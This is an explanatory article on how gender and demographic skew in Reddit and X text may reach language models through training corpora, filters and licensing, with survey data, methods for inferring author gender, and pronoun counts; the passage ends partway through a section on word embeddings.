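# Gender and demographic skew in social media text, and what language models learn from it

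## How text from Reddit and X reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from trillions of words of existing writing, most of it from the public web. Some of that writing comes from the social media sites Reddit, where users post, reply and vote in topic forums, and X, formerly Twitter. More men than women use Reddit, and people often assume that text written mostly by men produces models that favour men. Testing this assumption requires tracing the text from the forum to the finished model, because developers select, filter and sometimes rewrite it along the way. It also requires defining "skew" precisely, because the word covers at least four different things.

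### From corpus to assistant

A language model learns from a body of text called a corpus. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers measure its size in tokens. English text has somewhat more tokens than words. Dolma, an open corpus that Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues describe in *Dolma* (2024), holds about 2.3 trillion words and 3.1 trillion tokens.

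The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained a recent model family. Pretraining comes first and uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Midtraining is a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents follows. The resulting base model continues text. If someone types a question, it may well answer, or it may add three more questions, as a forum page might.

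Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks where software rewards success. For the largest of the original Olmo 3 models, training took about 56 days, about 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. Post-training is short, but it can strengthen, weaken or reverse patterns the model learned from its corpus. A test of a finished assistant is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned from Reddit text, unless someone has also tested the base model.

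### Posts and comments

The most direct route is to put Reddit posts into the corpus. Many models get their social media text this way, according to the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), and the usual supplier has been Pushshift, an archive that began collecting Reddit data in 2015. Dolma's makers used it, and they published the amounts:

| Source in Dolma | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
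|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub (code) | 210 | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar (papers) | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |

Reddit supplies about 3% of the tokens, though the same paper also gives a figure of 80 billion Reddit tokens, which would be 2.6%. That is much less than the web crawl supplies, but about twenty times as much as Wikipedia does. Reddit's share of documents is higher, at nearly 9%, because posts are short.

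To build Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments under 500 characters, opening posts under 400, and comments with fewer than three net upvotes. They also dropped deleted posts, posts marked as adult, and everything from a list of 26,123 subreddits (Reddit's name for its forums), including banned ones and any with a "not safe for work" tag on more than 10% of posts. As a result, a user who writes long, popular comments has far more weight in Dolma than one who posts one-line jokes. The share of men among Reddit's users is therefore only a rough guide to the share of Reddit tokens that men wrote, which could be higher or lower.

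Developers also have to decide what counts as one document. Soldaini and colleagues trained small models on three versions of the data: separate comments, comments from a thread joined into a dialogue, and whole threads. The models trained on separate comments did best on their tests, and Dolma uses that version. In it, a reply often appears without the comment it answers, and a "she" without the name it refers to. Other teams kept the conversation. For its *OPT* models (2022), Meta kept only the longest chain of replies in each thread, which cut the Reddit data by about two thirds.

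*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building a pretraining corpus, lists 59.1 billion tokens of conversation, mostly from Reddit. The conversation data includes only the longest chain for each post. Usernames are replaced with random strings, which removes one of the few clues to an author's gender. The data also excludes any conversation that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API, an automatic rating tool. A toxicity filter changes how people are described in the remaining text. If one group writes a disproportionate share of the text marked as toxic, the filter also reduces that group's share of the corpus.

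Raw Reddit text has since become less prominent in the Allen Institute's recipes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) divides OLMo 2's pretraining data into seven parts, none of which is Reddit: web pages, academic papers, arXiv papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical code and proofs, encyclopedic text, and program code. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes a set called "Reddit To Flashcards", which consists of questions and answers that a language model wrote from Reddit material. It makes up 5.9% of the mix, or roughly 6 billion tokens. The set may keep any skew in the original posts' subject matter, but the wording is no longer the users' own.

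### Pages that Reddit users voted for

Reddit has also shaped corpora that contain hardly any Reddit posts. For GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI built the WebText corpus from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The upvotes were an easily obtained sign that a person had found the page worth reading. OpenAI did not release WebText, so other researchers built a public copy, OpenWebText. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) reports that OpenWebText contains about 8.7 billion words.

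Reddit's users select the pages in OpenWebText, but other people write them. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, traced the pages to their sources and found mostly mainstream news. The BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources, with about 1.5% of documents each, and 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents. Reddit voters' interests determine which articles are included, while the gender balance of the writing depends on who writes for news outlets, sports sites and technology blogs.

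The same votes then influenced a much larger pool of text. To choose pages for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts, including WebText, from random web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the reference texts. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter using equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of high-quality text, and ran it on 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, articles about sport about 25 points higher, and articles about Christmas, dresses and holidays about 6 points lower. Only a third of the reference text came through Reddit votes, so the votes cannot explain all of these differences, but the experiment shows how the choice of subjects in a small corpus can unintentionally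 affect which subjects are favoured in a large one.

WebText is now dated, but Reddit votes can still influence which web pages a model learns from, even when its corpus has no Reddit section. OLMo 2's web pages come from a project called DCLM, which used a classifier to rank the pages in a large crawl and kept the top tenth. The DCLM team trained that classifier partly on high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations.

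### Licences, lawsuits and login screens

For years anyone could copy Reddit in bulk. In 2024 the company began selling access to its data for AI, first to Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and later that year to OpenAI (Fischer 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

Reddit's AI licensing is less settled in 2026. In July, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) relayed reports that Reddit would let the deal lapse. At the end of the month, Reddit announced its results without any new agreement, and its shares fell 21% in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Reddit's chief operating officer said that talks with partners were ongoing. Three months later, the company reported $48 million in quarterly revenue from sources other than advertising, including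 data licensing, and said it had more than 27 billion posts and comments.

On October 29 Reddit announced that it would become a site mainly for people who log in, with the first tests outside the United States. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that "access to Reddit's data corpus has to be intentional" and that most unauthorised copying happens through pages anyone can open without an account. Huffman also said that licensing will continue, under contracts that let Reddit decide what buyers may do with the data (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years*).

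Reddit has also sued Anthropic, alleging that the company scraped its forums to train the Claude models. In March 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court, a ruling that decided only where the case will be heard, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. A second suit accuses SerpApi, which sells scraped search results, of taking Reddit content for sale to the AI search company Perplexity. A judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

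The move from open archives to contracts has made skew harder to study. Dolma's Reddit data ends in March 2023. Companies with a licence can get newer posts, but outside researchers cannot see which ones they use. A licence also does not prove that a model learned from the text, because a chatbot can look up and cite a Reddit thread while answering a question without any change to the model itself.

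### X and Grok

Text from X has a more direct route into a language model because Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models, bought the platform in March 2025. X's November 2024 terms of service allow it to train AI models on users' posts, and in 2025 it barred outside developers from training large models on its content. Posts on X are therefore likely to matter more for Grok than for its competitors, though older copies of Twitter data still circulate and news articles quote posts at length. The share of Grok's training text that comes from X is not public.

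Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, in some cases not even its size. Press reports on Reddit's deals give prices but no token counts. To estimate Reddit's share of a model's training text, an outsider would also need to know which filters the developer applied and how often it repeated each source, since developers routinely repeat some texts and use only a small part of others. Reddit makes up about 3% of Dolma, an open corpus, but applying that figure to any commercial model would be a guess.

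### Four meanings of skew

Authorship skew is the difference between the share of the text that a group writes and a stated reference, such as the group's share of the population. Topic skew exists when subjects that interest one group more take up more than their share of the text. Mention skew exists when the text refers to one group more often than another, by pronouns, names or nouns. Valuation skew exists when the text describes one group more favourably than another.

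Two threads can match in who writes them, what they discuss and how often they mention women, yet differ in how they judge the women they mention. Suppose ten men on a politics subreddit discuss a budget presented by a female finance minister. They call her clueless, mock her figures and say she owes the job to her party's need for a female face. They refer to her forty times and to her male predecessor five times. Now suppose the same men refer to each minister just as often, but admire the budget, praise her grasp of detail and hope she will run for prime minister. A researcher who counted authors or pronouns would get identical results for the two threads, but a model would have very different sentences to learn from.

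If ten women, instead of men, had written the first thread word for word, a model would have received exactly the same tokens. A model has no access to an author's gender except through the text, so authorship skew can affect it only where men and women write differently, about different things, or with different judgements of people.

In a trained model, an association is a learned statistical link between a group and a word, role or trait. For example, a model may be more likely to continue "the nurse said that" with "she" than with "he". A model has a preference between groups if it systematically favours one when everything else is equal, as when it compares two identical CVs, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and keeps recommending the woman.

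## Who writes the text, and how that is measured

A language model learns from tokens, so the authorship skew in its corpus depends on how many tokens each group wrote. Surveys rarely measure that. They ask people which sites they use, which gives each group's share of users. Researchers with an archive of comments can count the accounts that post, which gives a share of posters. Either can be far from the share of tokens, because many users only read and a few posters write far more than the rest. Discussions of bias in AI often overlook this and treat the share of men among Reddit's users as men's share of Reddit's text.

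A survey of who uses a site doesn't measure how much of its text men write. Suppose a survey finds that 54% of users are men, and the average man writes twice as much as the average woman. Out of every 100 users, the 54 men write 108 units of text and the 46 women write 46, so men write 108/154 of the text, or about 70%. If the average woman writes twice as much as the average man, men write 54/146 of the text, or about 37%.

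### Who uses Reddit and X

The 54% in this example is realistic. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026 and found that 27% of men and 23% of women use Reddit, while 23% of men and 14% of women use X. Because the United States has about as many men as women, men make up roughly 54% (27/50) of Reddit's adult American users and 62% (23/37) of X's.

The table below gives the percentage of each group who said they ever use the site. The older column comes from Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, an undated table whose totals match Pew's 2021 survey.

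| US adults | Reddit, about 2021 | Reddit, 2026 | X, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| Women | 12% | 23% | 14% |
| Aged 18–29 | 36% | 40% | 31% |
| Aged 30–49 | 22% | 35% | 20% |
| Aged 50–64 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Aged 65 and over | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| White | 17% | 25% | 16% |
| Black | 17% | 26% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Asian | – | 43% | 27% |
| High school or less | 9% | 12% | 14% |
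| Some college | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| College graduate | 26% | 36% | 22% |

Women's use of Reddit nearly doubled between the two surveys, while men's rose by only four points. Part of the increase may be due to Pew's switch from telephone interviews to web and paper questionnaires in 2023. Men were about two thirds of the site's American users in both 2013 and 2021. In 2013, 8% of men online and 4% of women online used Reddit, according to MarTech's *Who Reads Reddit?*. The gap was also narrower in 2025 than in 2021. Pew found in 2025 that 29% of men and 23% of women used Reddit, and 25% of men and 16% of women used X, according to the trade magazine JCK.

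A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit users were men (Barthel, Stocking and colleagues, *Nearly Eight-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*). Many writers still give the figure as 71%, which was the share of men among people who got news on Reddit. The mistake is easy to make because the text of the relevant chapter's web version, Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, mentions only the 71%. Gururangan and colleagues made it in a footnote that combines the news users' gender and age with the political views of all users. Fortune (2016) reported about 70% men among all users, but it was covering the study's first edition, and Pew reweighted its data three months later. All these figures are ten years old and not very precise, since the survey reached only 288 Reddit users, which gives a sampling error of at least five points either way.

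Gender is now one of the smaller demographic differences among Reddit's American users. College graduates are three times as likely to use the site as people with no education beyond high school, and adults under 30 are more than six times as likely as those over 65. Researchers studying whose writing is missing from recent Reddit text could start with older people and people without degrees.

These surveys cover American adults, so they leave out teenagers and everyone abroad. *She's Reddit* (Thelwall and Stuart, 2018) notes that the United States accounted for 59% of visits to Reddit in April 2018, and the gender balance of the other 41% could be quite different. Each survey also describes users at one moment, while a corpus contains text written over many years. Dolma's Reddit comments stop in March 2023, and most were written when men were around two thirds of American users. A model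 trained on that archive today learns from the old mix of users, even if many women have joined since.

### How much each group writes

Someone who opens a site every day is more likely to write on it than someone who visits twice a year, so frequency of use is a better guide to how much text each group writes than whether they use the site at all. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 15% of men and 6% of women used X daily. On those figures, men were about 71% of daily users, compared with 61% of all X users that year. The survey has no comparable figure for Reddit because it covered frequency of use for only four platforms.

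Pew also measured who wrote the tweets on Twitter, as X was then called. In *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, Wojcik and Hughes (2019) found that the most prolific 10% of adult American users created 80% of the tweets from that population. Women made up 65% of the top 10% and 48% of the other users, according to Pew's summary of the study. If men and women within each group tweeted equally often, women wrote about 62% of the tweets (0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 48%), although they were half of the users.

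This count includes retweets, which repeat someone else's words, so women's share of original text could be higher or lower than 62%. The count is also out of date, because Twitter has changed owners since 2019 and its users have changed too. In 2023 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use the platform, but by 2025 Republicans were more likely to use it. Women may therefore have written most of the text in a model trained on an old Twitter archive, while men may write most new posts on X.

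Reddit's comments are also unevenly distributed among its users. Barthel and colleagues studied about 350,000 comments that named a presidential candidate in 2015 and found that roughly 100,000 people had written them. Some 60% of those people wrote one such comment, while a quarter wrote three or more. The study did not break this down by gender, because Reddit does not ask users for their gender.

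Thelwall and Stuart estimated the gender of Reddit commenters from their usernames. They searched the usernames of people who had commented between December 2005 and February 2018 for 4,772 first names that belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time in the 1990 US census. "MikeThelwall" and "Mike33" would both count as men. Most people on Reddit use invented names, so the method assigned a gender to only 4.9% of 3.7 billion comments. Thelwall and Stuart kept at most one of these comments per user per month so that heavy users would not dominate the results. Women's names accounted for 24.2% of the 36 million comments that remained.

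Because of the monthly cap, the 24.2% is closer to women's share of the people who commented in a typical month than to their share of Reddit's text. The cap removes the extra comments of heavy users, so we cannot use the figure to tell who writes the most.

The count of 24% women is lower than the 33% that Pew found among American Reddit users in 2016, and there are at least two possible reasons. Women on Reddit may have commented in fewer months than men, or they may have been more reluctant to put a first name in a username, perhaps to avoid unwanted attention. If women put a first name in their usernames about two thirds as often as men, a site with 33% women would produce a count of 24% even with no difference in commenting. Thelwall and Stuart estimate, from earlier work on YouTube, that their method overstates men's presence by up to 3.5%, which is too little to explain the gap.

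They also noticed that women's comments were longer on average, mainly because men wrote more comments of ten words or fewer. Women's share of Reddit's words was therefore probably higher than their share of its comments. Length filters such as Dolma's 500-character minimum can add to this effect, since they remove more of men's comments than women's if men write more of the very short ones. The size of this effect depends on who writes the comments just above the cut-off, where the difference between men and women may be smaller.

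### Different forums, different authors

Reddit's overall average conceals large differences between subreddits. Of the 100 with the most comments in Thelwall and Stuart's data, 97 had more comments from men's names than from women's. The proportion of women ranged from about one in eight to about two in three:

| Subreddit | Comments from women's names |
|---|---|
| r/FantasyFootball | 12.6% |
| r/Programming | 16.0% |
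| r/Politics | 20.5% |
| r/ExplainLikeImFive | 23.1% |
| r/AskReddit | 27.2% |
| r/Books | 30.1% |
| r/Aww (pictures of cute things) | 34.5% |
| r/Sex | 40.2% |
| r/Relationships | 53.2% |
| r/TwoXChromosomes (women's perspectives) | 56.2% |
| r/AskWomen | 65.0% |

A developer who includes or excludes subreddits is therefore also choosing authors, usually unintentionally. Removing sports forums would raise women's share of the remaining text, and removing relationship advice would lower it. An adult-content filter that removed both r/Sex and the pornographic r/GoneWild, where 22.4% of comments came from women's names, would have opposing effects on that share. In r/ExplainLikeImFive, which supplied some of the examples of good writing for DCLM's web filter, women's share is close to the site average.

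Men and women also wrote about different things within the same forum. For every word in each subreddit, Thelwall and Stuart compared the proportion of women's comments containing it with the proportion of men's, and corrected for the many differences that millions of such comparisons would produce by chance. In r/Gaming, the word "girl" appeared in 0.55% of women's comments and 0.33% of men's. They found differences in subject matter, not just style, in 58 of the 100 subreddits. On r/AskReddit, women's comments were more likely to contain words such as "mom", "family" and "baby", and men's to contain "game", "team" and "win". On r/News, women wrote more about health, rape and teachers. On r/TwoXChromosomes, men wrote more about Donald Trump and government, and women more about contraception and periods.

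Thelwall and Stuart are rightly cautious about generalizing from this to men's and women's interests. Few women comment on r/Music, but that may be because few women were on Reddit, because the moderators put them off, or because women who like music talk about it somewhere else. Users also imitate one another, so a single popular post can make a word look typical of one gender. Thelwall and Stuart suspect that something like this happened with "doll" in r/Creepy. Women also wrote fewer very short comments, which gave the tests more of their words to analyze, so the tests identified more words as typical of women than of men. Whatever the causes, if women mostly write in certain forums and about certain subjects, a corpus with more of their writing will usually have more of those subjects.

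### How researchers infer an author's gender

Asking people is the simplest method. In a 2011 survey of 734 r/Atheism users, described by Thelwall and Stuart, 64% were men, 17% were women and 19% did not give a gender. Women were therefore 21% of those who gave a gender, close to the 22.1% that Thelwall and Stuart found for the same subreddit using usernames. But because the gender of the remaining 19% is unknown, the true share of women among respondents could have been anywhere from 17% to 36%.

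Researchers who cannot ask users their gender can search for posts that state it, in phrases such as "I am a male" or "as a mother of two". Such statements are usually true, but a search will also pick up jokes, quotations and fiction. It misses everyone who never mentions their gender, and it probably finds more people in discussions of dating, where gender comes up more often, than in discussions of graphics cards.

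On some subreddits, users can display a short tag, called flair, beside their name, and in advice forums the tag often gives their gender. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, used flair to label 6,982 users from nine subreddits: 2,991 women, 2,842 men and 1,149 people whose flair identified them as trans. They discarded anyone whose flair pointed to more than one category, and they warn that a tag may refer to sex or to gender depending on the forum. Flair gives good labels for a few thousand people, but we can't use it to estimate how many women are on Reddit. The sample has nearly equal numbers of men and women because most of it comes from subreddits like r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, where people go to talk as men or as women.

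Inferring gender from first names lets researchers cover far more people, but with more mistakes. Some names are men's names in Italy and women's names in the United States, and "Ali" may be short for Alison. A name list from the American census also works badly for people whose names are rare in the United States. Wyss and Overdorf call first names an unreliable proxy for gender. The method also does not work on any corpus without usernames, such as the one in *Data, Data Everywhere*.

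Inferring gender from membership of a community is riskier still. In Thelwall and Stuart's data, 35% of the comments on r/AskWomen came from users with men's names, and 26% of those on r/AskMen came from users with women's names.

The remaining option is to train a classifier to guess gender from the writing. It can label any text, including text with no username, but it may be recognising the topic instead. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) demonstrated this problem in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, using models that judge whether two Reddit posts have the same author. When they drew the posts by different authors at random from across Reddit, a model trained on such pairs scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.58 when the posts by different authors came from a single conversation, so that the topic no longer revealed the answer. Models trained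 on pairs from the same conversation reached 0.69 on that harder test.

The same can happen with gender. A classifier that has learned that talk about football comes from men will count a woman who writes about football as a man. Its estimate of authorship skew then partly measures topic skew, so researchers cannot use it to find out whether men and women write about different subjects. Thelwall and Stuart decided against inferring gender from posts for this reason. Wyss and Overdorf add that such classifiers generally do worse outside the forums they were trained on.

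Writing does contain clues to its author. In one of Wyss and Overdorf's experiments, a program had to name the author of a text from a list that left out the real author. It tended to pick someone who shared the author's gender, age group or native language. But the program had learned from about 5,000 words by each person on the list, while a corpus often contains only one short comment by a given author.

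Bots and AI-written posts complicate all of these methods. A bot has no gender, but it may have a name like "Mike33", and a text classifier will still assign it to one group or the other. If bots write 10% of the tokens, men 63% and women 27%, then men wrote 70% of the human text but 63% of the total, so researchers should specify which share they are reporting. When a person posts text that a chatbot wrote, a username or flair still correctly indicates the poster's gender, but a text classifier bases its label on the chatbot's style. As more people post such text, the gender of account holders will become a poorer guide to what a model can learn from their posts.

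### Correcting for wrong guesses

If researchers know how often a method is wrong, they can correct the total even though they cannot tell which guesses were mistaken. Let *p* be the true share of men, *s* the proportion of men whom the method labels as men, and *t* the proportion of women whom it labels as women. The share that it labels as men, *q*, consists of the men it got right plus the women it got wrong:

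q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

With 70% men and 80% accuracy for both groups, q = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62, so the estimate is 62% men instead of 70%. When accuracy is equal, mistakes pull the estimate towards an even split, because the larger group has more members to mislabel. Unequal accuracy can push the estimate further from an even split. In the same population, a classifier that correctly labels 90% of men and 60% of women would give an estimate of 75% men.

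Rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

p = (q − 1 + t) / (s + t − 1)

In the first example this gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.70, the correct value. Dividing by 0.60 also enlarges errors, so a one-point error in *q* becomes a 1.7-point error in *p*. Wrong accuracy figures also distort the result. A researcher who believed the method was 85% accurate when it was 80% accurate would estimate that 67% are men. If *s* and *t* add up to 1, the method is no better than guessing and no correction is possible.

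The accuracy figures must come from the kind of text the researcher is studying. A classifier that is 80% accurate on advice forums may do much worse on sports forums. The formula corrects only for people the method labelled wrongly, not for those it could not label, who wrote 95% of the comments in Thelwall and Stuart's study. It also does not convert a share of people into a share of tokens. To do that, a researcher has to weight each author by how much they wrote and weight the accuracy rates in the same way. The same errors would affect a developer who tried to balance a corpus by reweighting men's and women's documents.

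### The estimate that women wrote 26.5% of GPT-3's training text

Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, attempted something more ambitious: an estimate for the whole training corpus of a well-known model. They concluded that women wrote 26.5% of the text behind GPT-3, which they call ChatGPT-3. OpenAI had published the proportions in which it mixed its sources. Kuntz and Silva assigned each source a share of female authorship, multiplied the two and added up the results:

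| Source | Share of training mix | Assumed share by women | What the assumption rests on | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 60% | 19% | Average for patents, Wikipedia and news | 11.4 points |
| WebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 22% | 31% | Women among Reddit's users in 2016 | 6.8 points |
| Two collections of books | 16% | 50% | Authors of recently published books | 8.0 points |
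| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Women among editors worldwide in 2011 | 0.3 points |

The arithmetic is correct, and it was sensible to use each source's share of the training mix instead of its raw size, since OpenAI repeated some sources more than others. The problem is the third column, especially the 19% figure for Common Crawl, which makes up most of the text.

To get that number, Kuntz and Silva used patents, Wikipedia and news, the kinds of site that stood out among the 25 largest in C4, a public, cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. They weighted the three equally, although C4 has about five times as much text from its patent site as from Wikipedia. The 25 sites together supply only about 1% of C4. The estimate omits the writers of company websites, shops, blogs and forums, which make up much of the web. Kuntz and Silva acknowledge that including blogs would probably raise women's share.

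Several of the figures also measure something other than writing. The 13% for patents is women's share of American patent owners, but a lawyer may well have drafted the application, and 22% of registered patent attorneys and agents were women in 2020. The 9% for Wikipedia is women's share of editors, not of the words contributed. The figure for books covers new titles, but OpenAI has never said which books it used.

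For WebText2, the 31% describes the people who shared links on Reddit, not the people who wrote the linked pages. Those pages were mostly news, so the gender balance of journalism would be a better starting point. The 31% probably comes from the first edition of Pew's 2016 study, since the revised edition has 33%.

Kuntz and Silva mention other published figures for some of these groups, and using them changes the total. The highest alternatives are 22% for patents (the attorneys), 15% for Wikipedia (American editors) and 46% for news (a 2023 Pew survey of American reporters). With those, and with the news figure applied to WebText2 as well, women's share comes to about 35%. The lowest figure for news is 27%, from a survey of American journalists between 2012 and 2016. Using it for both news and WebText2, and changing nothing else, gives about 24%. This range of 24% to 35% still assumes that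 three kinds of website can represent the whole web. If women wrote 40% of the Common Crawl text, the original calculation would give 39%.

Kuntz and Silva describe making "vaguely educated guesses about the true contents of training corpuses", and their main complaint is that OpenAI disclosed too little for anyone to do better. Readers can reasonably conclude from their work that men probably wrote more than half of GPT-3's training text. The 26.5% figure is not precise to a tenth of a percent, and it does not apply to other models, whose sources and proportions differ. It also does not cover Reddit posts, which OpenAI did not list among its sources.

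Kuntz and Silva ask whether it is any surprise that models "remain biased against female job applicants" if authorship slants towards men. An estimate of authorship cannot explain this bias, because it does not show how men and women write about women, or what a model learns from either. Fine-tuning models on men's or women's text tests this more directly.

### How quality filters change whose writing remains

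Developers discard most of the text they collect, so even a perfect count of who wrote the raw text would not describe the corpus. Filters meant to select good writing can remove one group's text more often than another's. Suppose men wrote 60% of a set of documents, and a filter keeps half of men's documents and 40% of women's. Men's share of the remaining documents is then 30/46, or 65%. A second filter with the same rates would raise it to 70%.

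Gururangan and colleagues provide the best evidence that filters do favour some authors. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter, averaged its scores for each of 968 American high school newspapers, and compared the averages with data on the schools and their neighbourhoods. Newspapers from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was small on its own. The average score rose by one point with a doubling of house prices, or with a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults who were college graduates. Together, the factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools. But these advantages tend to occur in the same places, so the difference between a rich suburb and a poor rural county was larger than the effect of any single factor.

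A high score was also a poor guide to quality in the ordinary sense. News sites with a poor record for accuracy scored as well as reliable ones. When Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question affected the score far more than the grade did. The filter gave very high scores to essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and low scores to essays that drew on personal experience to discuss whether it is best to travel in a group.

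They did not test for gender because they had data on schools, not individual students. But besides favouring sport over food, the filter scored opinion pieces containing "I", "we" or "you" about five points lower than those without. Kuntz and Silva cite research finding that women use more pronouns than men, and that male bloggers write more about politics, technology and money while female bloggers write more about their personal lives. The filter would therefore probably remove more of women's writing.

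Other results suggest that filtering could raise women's share of the text. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and women wrote longer comments than men on Reddit. Articles on a topic that the researchers' software summarised with the words "people, women, media" scored 20 points higher than articles about food. The net effect on women's share could be in either direction, and measuring it would require a set of documents whose authors' gender is known, scored before and after filtering.

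The effects of cruder filters are clearer. Many developers delete any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms, as was done in making C4. This method doesn't distinguish insults from support group discussions or jokes between friends, and Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that it disproportionately removes text by and about minorities.

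## Whom and what the text is about

The gender of a corpus's authors is a poor guide to the gender of the people they write about. A woman reporting on a men's football match mostly writes "he", and a man asking for advice about his wife writes "she". On a dating forum for straight men, nearly all the authors could be men while most of the gendered pronouns are female. Mention skew and topic skew therefore need to be measured separately from author skew.

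Suppose men write 70% of a corpus, and 65% of the gendered pronouns in men's text are male, compared with 55% in women's text. If men and women use gendered pronouns equally often, 62% of all gendered pronouns in the corpus are male (0.70 × 65 + 0.30 × 55). If women wrote half the text, that share would fall to 60%. Changing the mix of authors has a large effect on mention skew only if men and women differ greatly in whom they mention.

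Men and women may also differ in how often they refer to other people. *Linguistic gender congruity differentially correlates with film and novel ratings* describes a study of personal ads in which women used more third-person singular pronouns than men. If that holds more widely, adding women's writing to a corpus could make "he" as well as "she" more frequent.

The topics in a corpus also affect whom it mentions. Most politicians are men, so a corpus with a lot of political discussion will mention men often, whoever writes it. A corpus with a lot of programming advice may mention few individuals of either gender.

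### Pronouns in training corpora

The easiest way to measure mention skew is to count pronouns, and a few developers have published the results. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, gives figures for the English part of the training data. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias tests, covers four public sources and repeats the figures that Google published for its PaLM model in 2022. *BeanCounter* (2024) describes a newer open corpus of business filings. All of them count the documents that contain at least one form of "she" (including "her", "hers" and "herself") or of "he":

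| Corpus | Documents with "she" | Documents with "he" | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News (technology forum) | 7.2% | 27.3% | 3.8 |
| English Wikipedia | 14.4% | 39.5% | 2.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 23.6% | 52.5% | 2.2 |
| PaLM training data | 14% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Common Crawl (web pages, cleaned) | 26.6% | 47.9% | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 training data | 21.4% | 38.2% | 1.8 |
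| BeanCounter (business filings) | 20.3% | 33.1% | 1.6 |

For Llama 2 and BeanCounter, the published percentages cover only documents with a personal pronoun such as "he", "she" or "they". The table converts them to shares of all documents. People sometimes quote the Llama 2 figures, 28% and 51%, as if they covered the whole corpus.

"He" is more common than "she" in every source, but the ratio varies a lot. Hacker News has the highest ratio and the lowest percentages, probably because its users mostly discuss software and companies. The pages that Reddit users linked to contain "he" more often than the general web crawl does, and "she" less often. These pages are probably mostly news, like those in OpenWebText, so the difference may have more to do with which stories Reddit users shared than with how they write. None of these counts covers Reddit posts separately.

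Document counts don't show how often each pronoun appears, because a page with one "she" and forty "he"s adds one to each count. *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how models handle pronouns, counted the words themselves, although one of its captions calls them documents. "He" made up 61% of the uses of "he" and "she" in C4, 70% in the Pile, an open corpus used for many earlier models, and 74% in OpenWebText. OpenWebText, whose pages were chosen through Reddit, again has the largest skew.

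### When "he" means anyone

In the generic masculine, a writer uses "he" for a person of unknown gender, as in "a driver must always check his mirrors". This inflates counts of men that are based on pronouns. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) compared the actions linked to each gender in a web corpus and a corpus of tweets, and found signs of the generic masculine in the web corpus. Vague phrases containing "do" had a very strong masculine skew there, presumably because writers use "he" for people in general. The two corpora shared none of their ten most masculine actions and none of their ten most feminine, so the choice of corpus can completely change which actions look typical of men or women.

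Writers may also treat men as the standard example of a person even when they use neutral words. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) tested this in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, using word embeddings computed from 630 billion words of Common Crawl text. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word from the words that appear around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The similarity score between two words has a maximum of 1. "Scientist" scores 0.77 with "researcher", 0.20 with "smart" and 0.04 with "instead".

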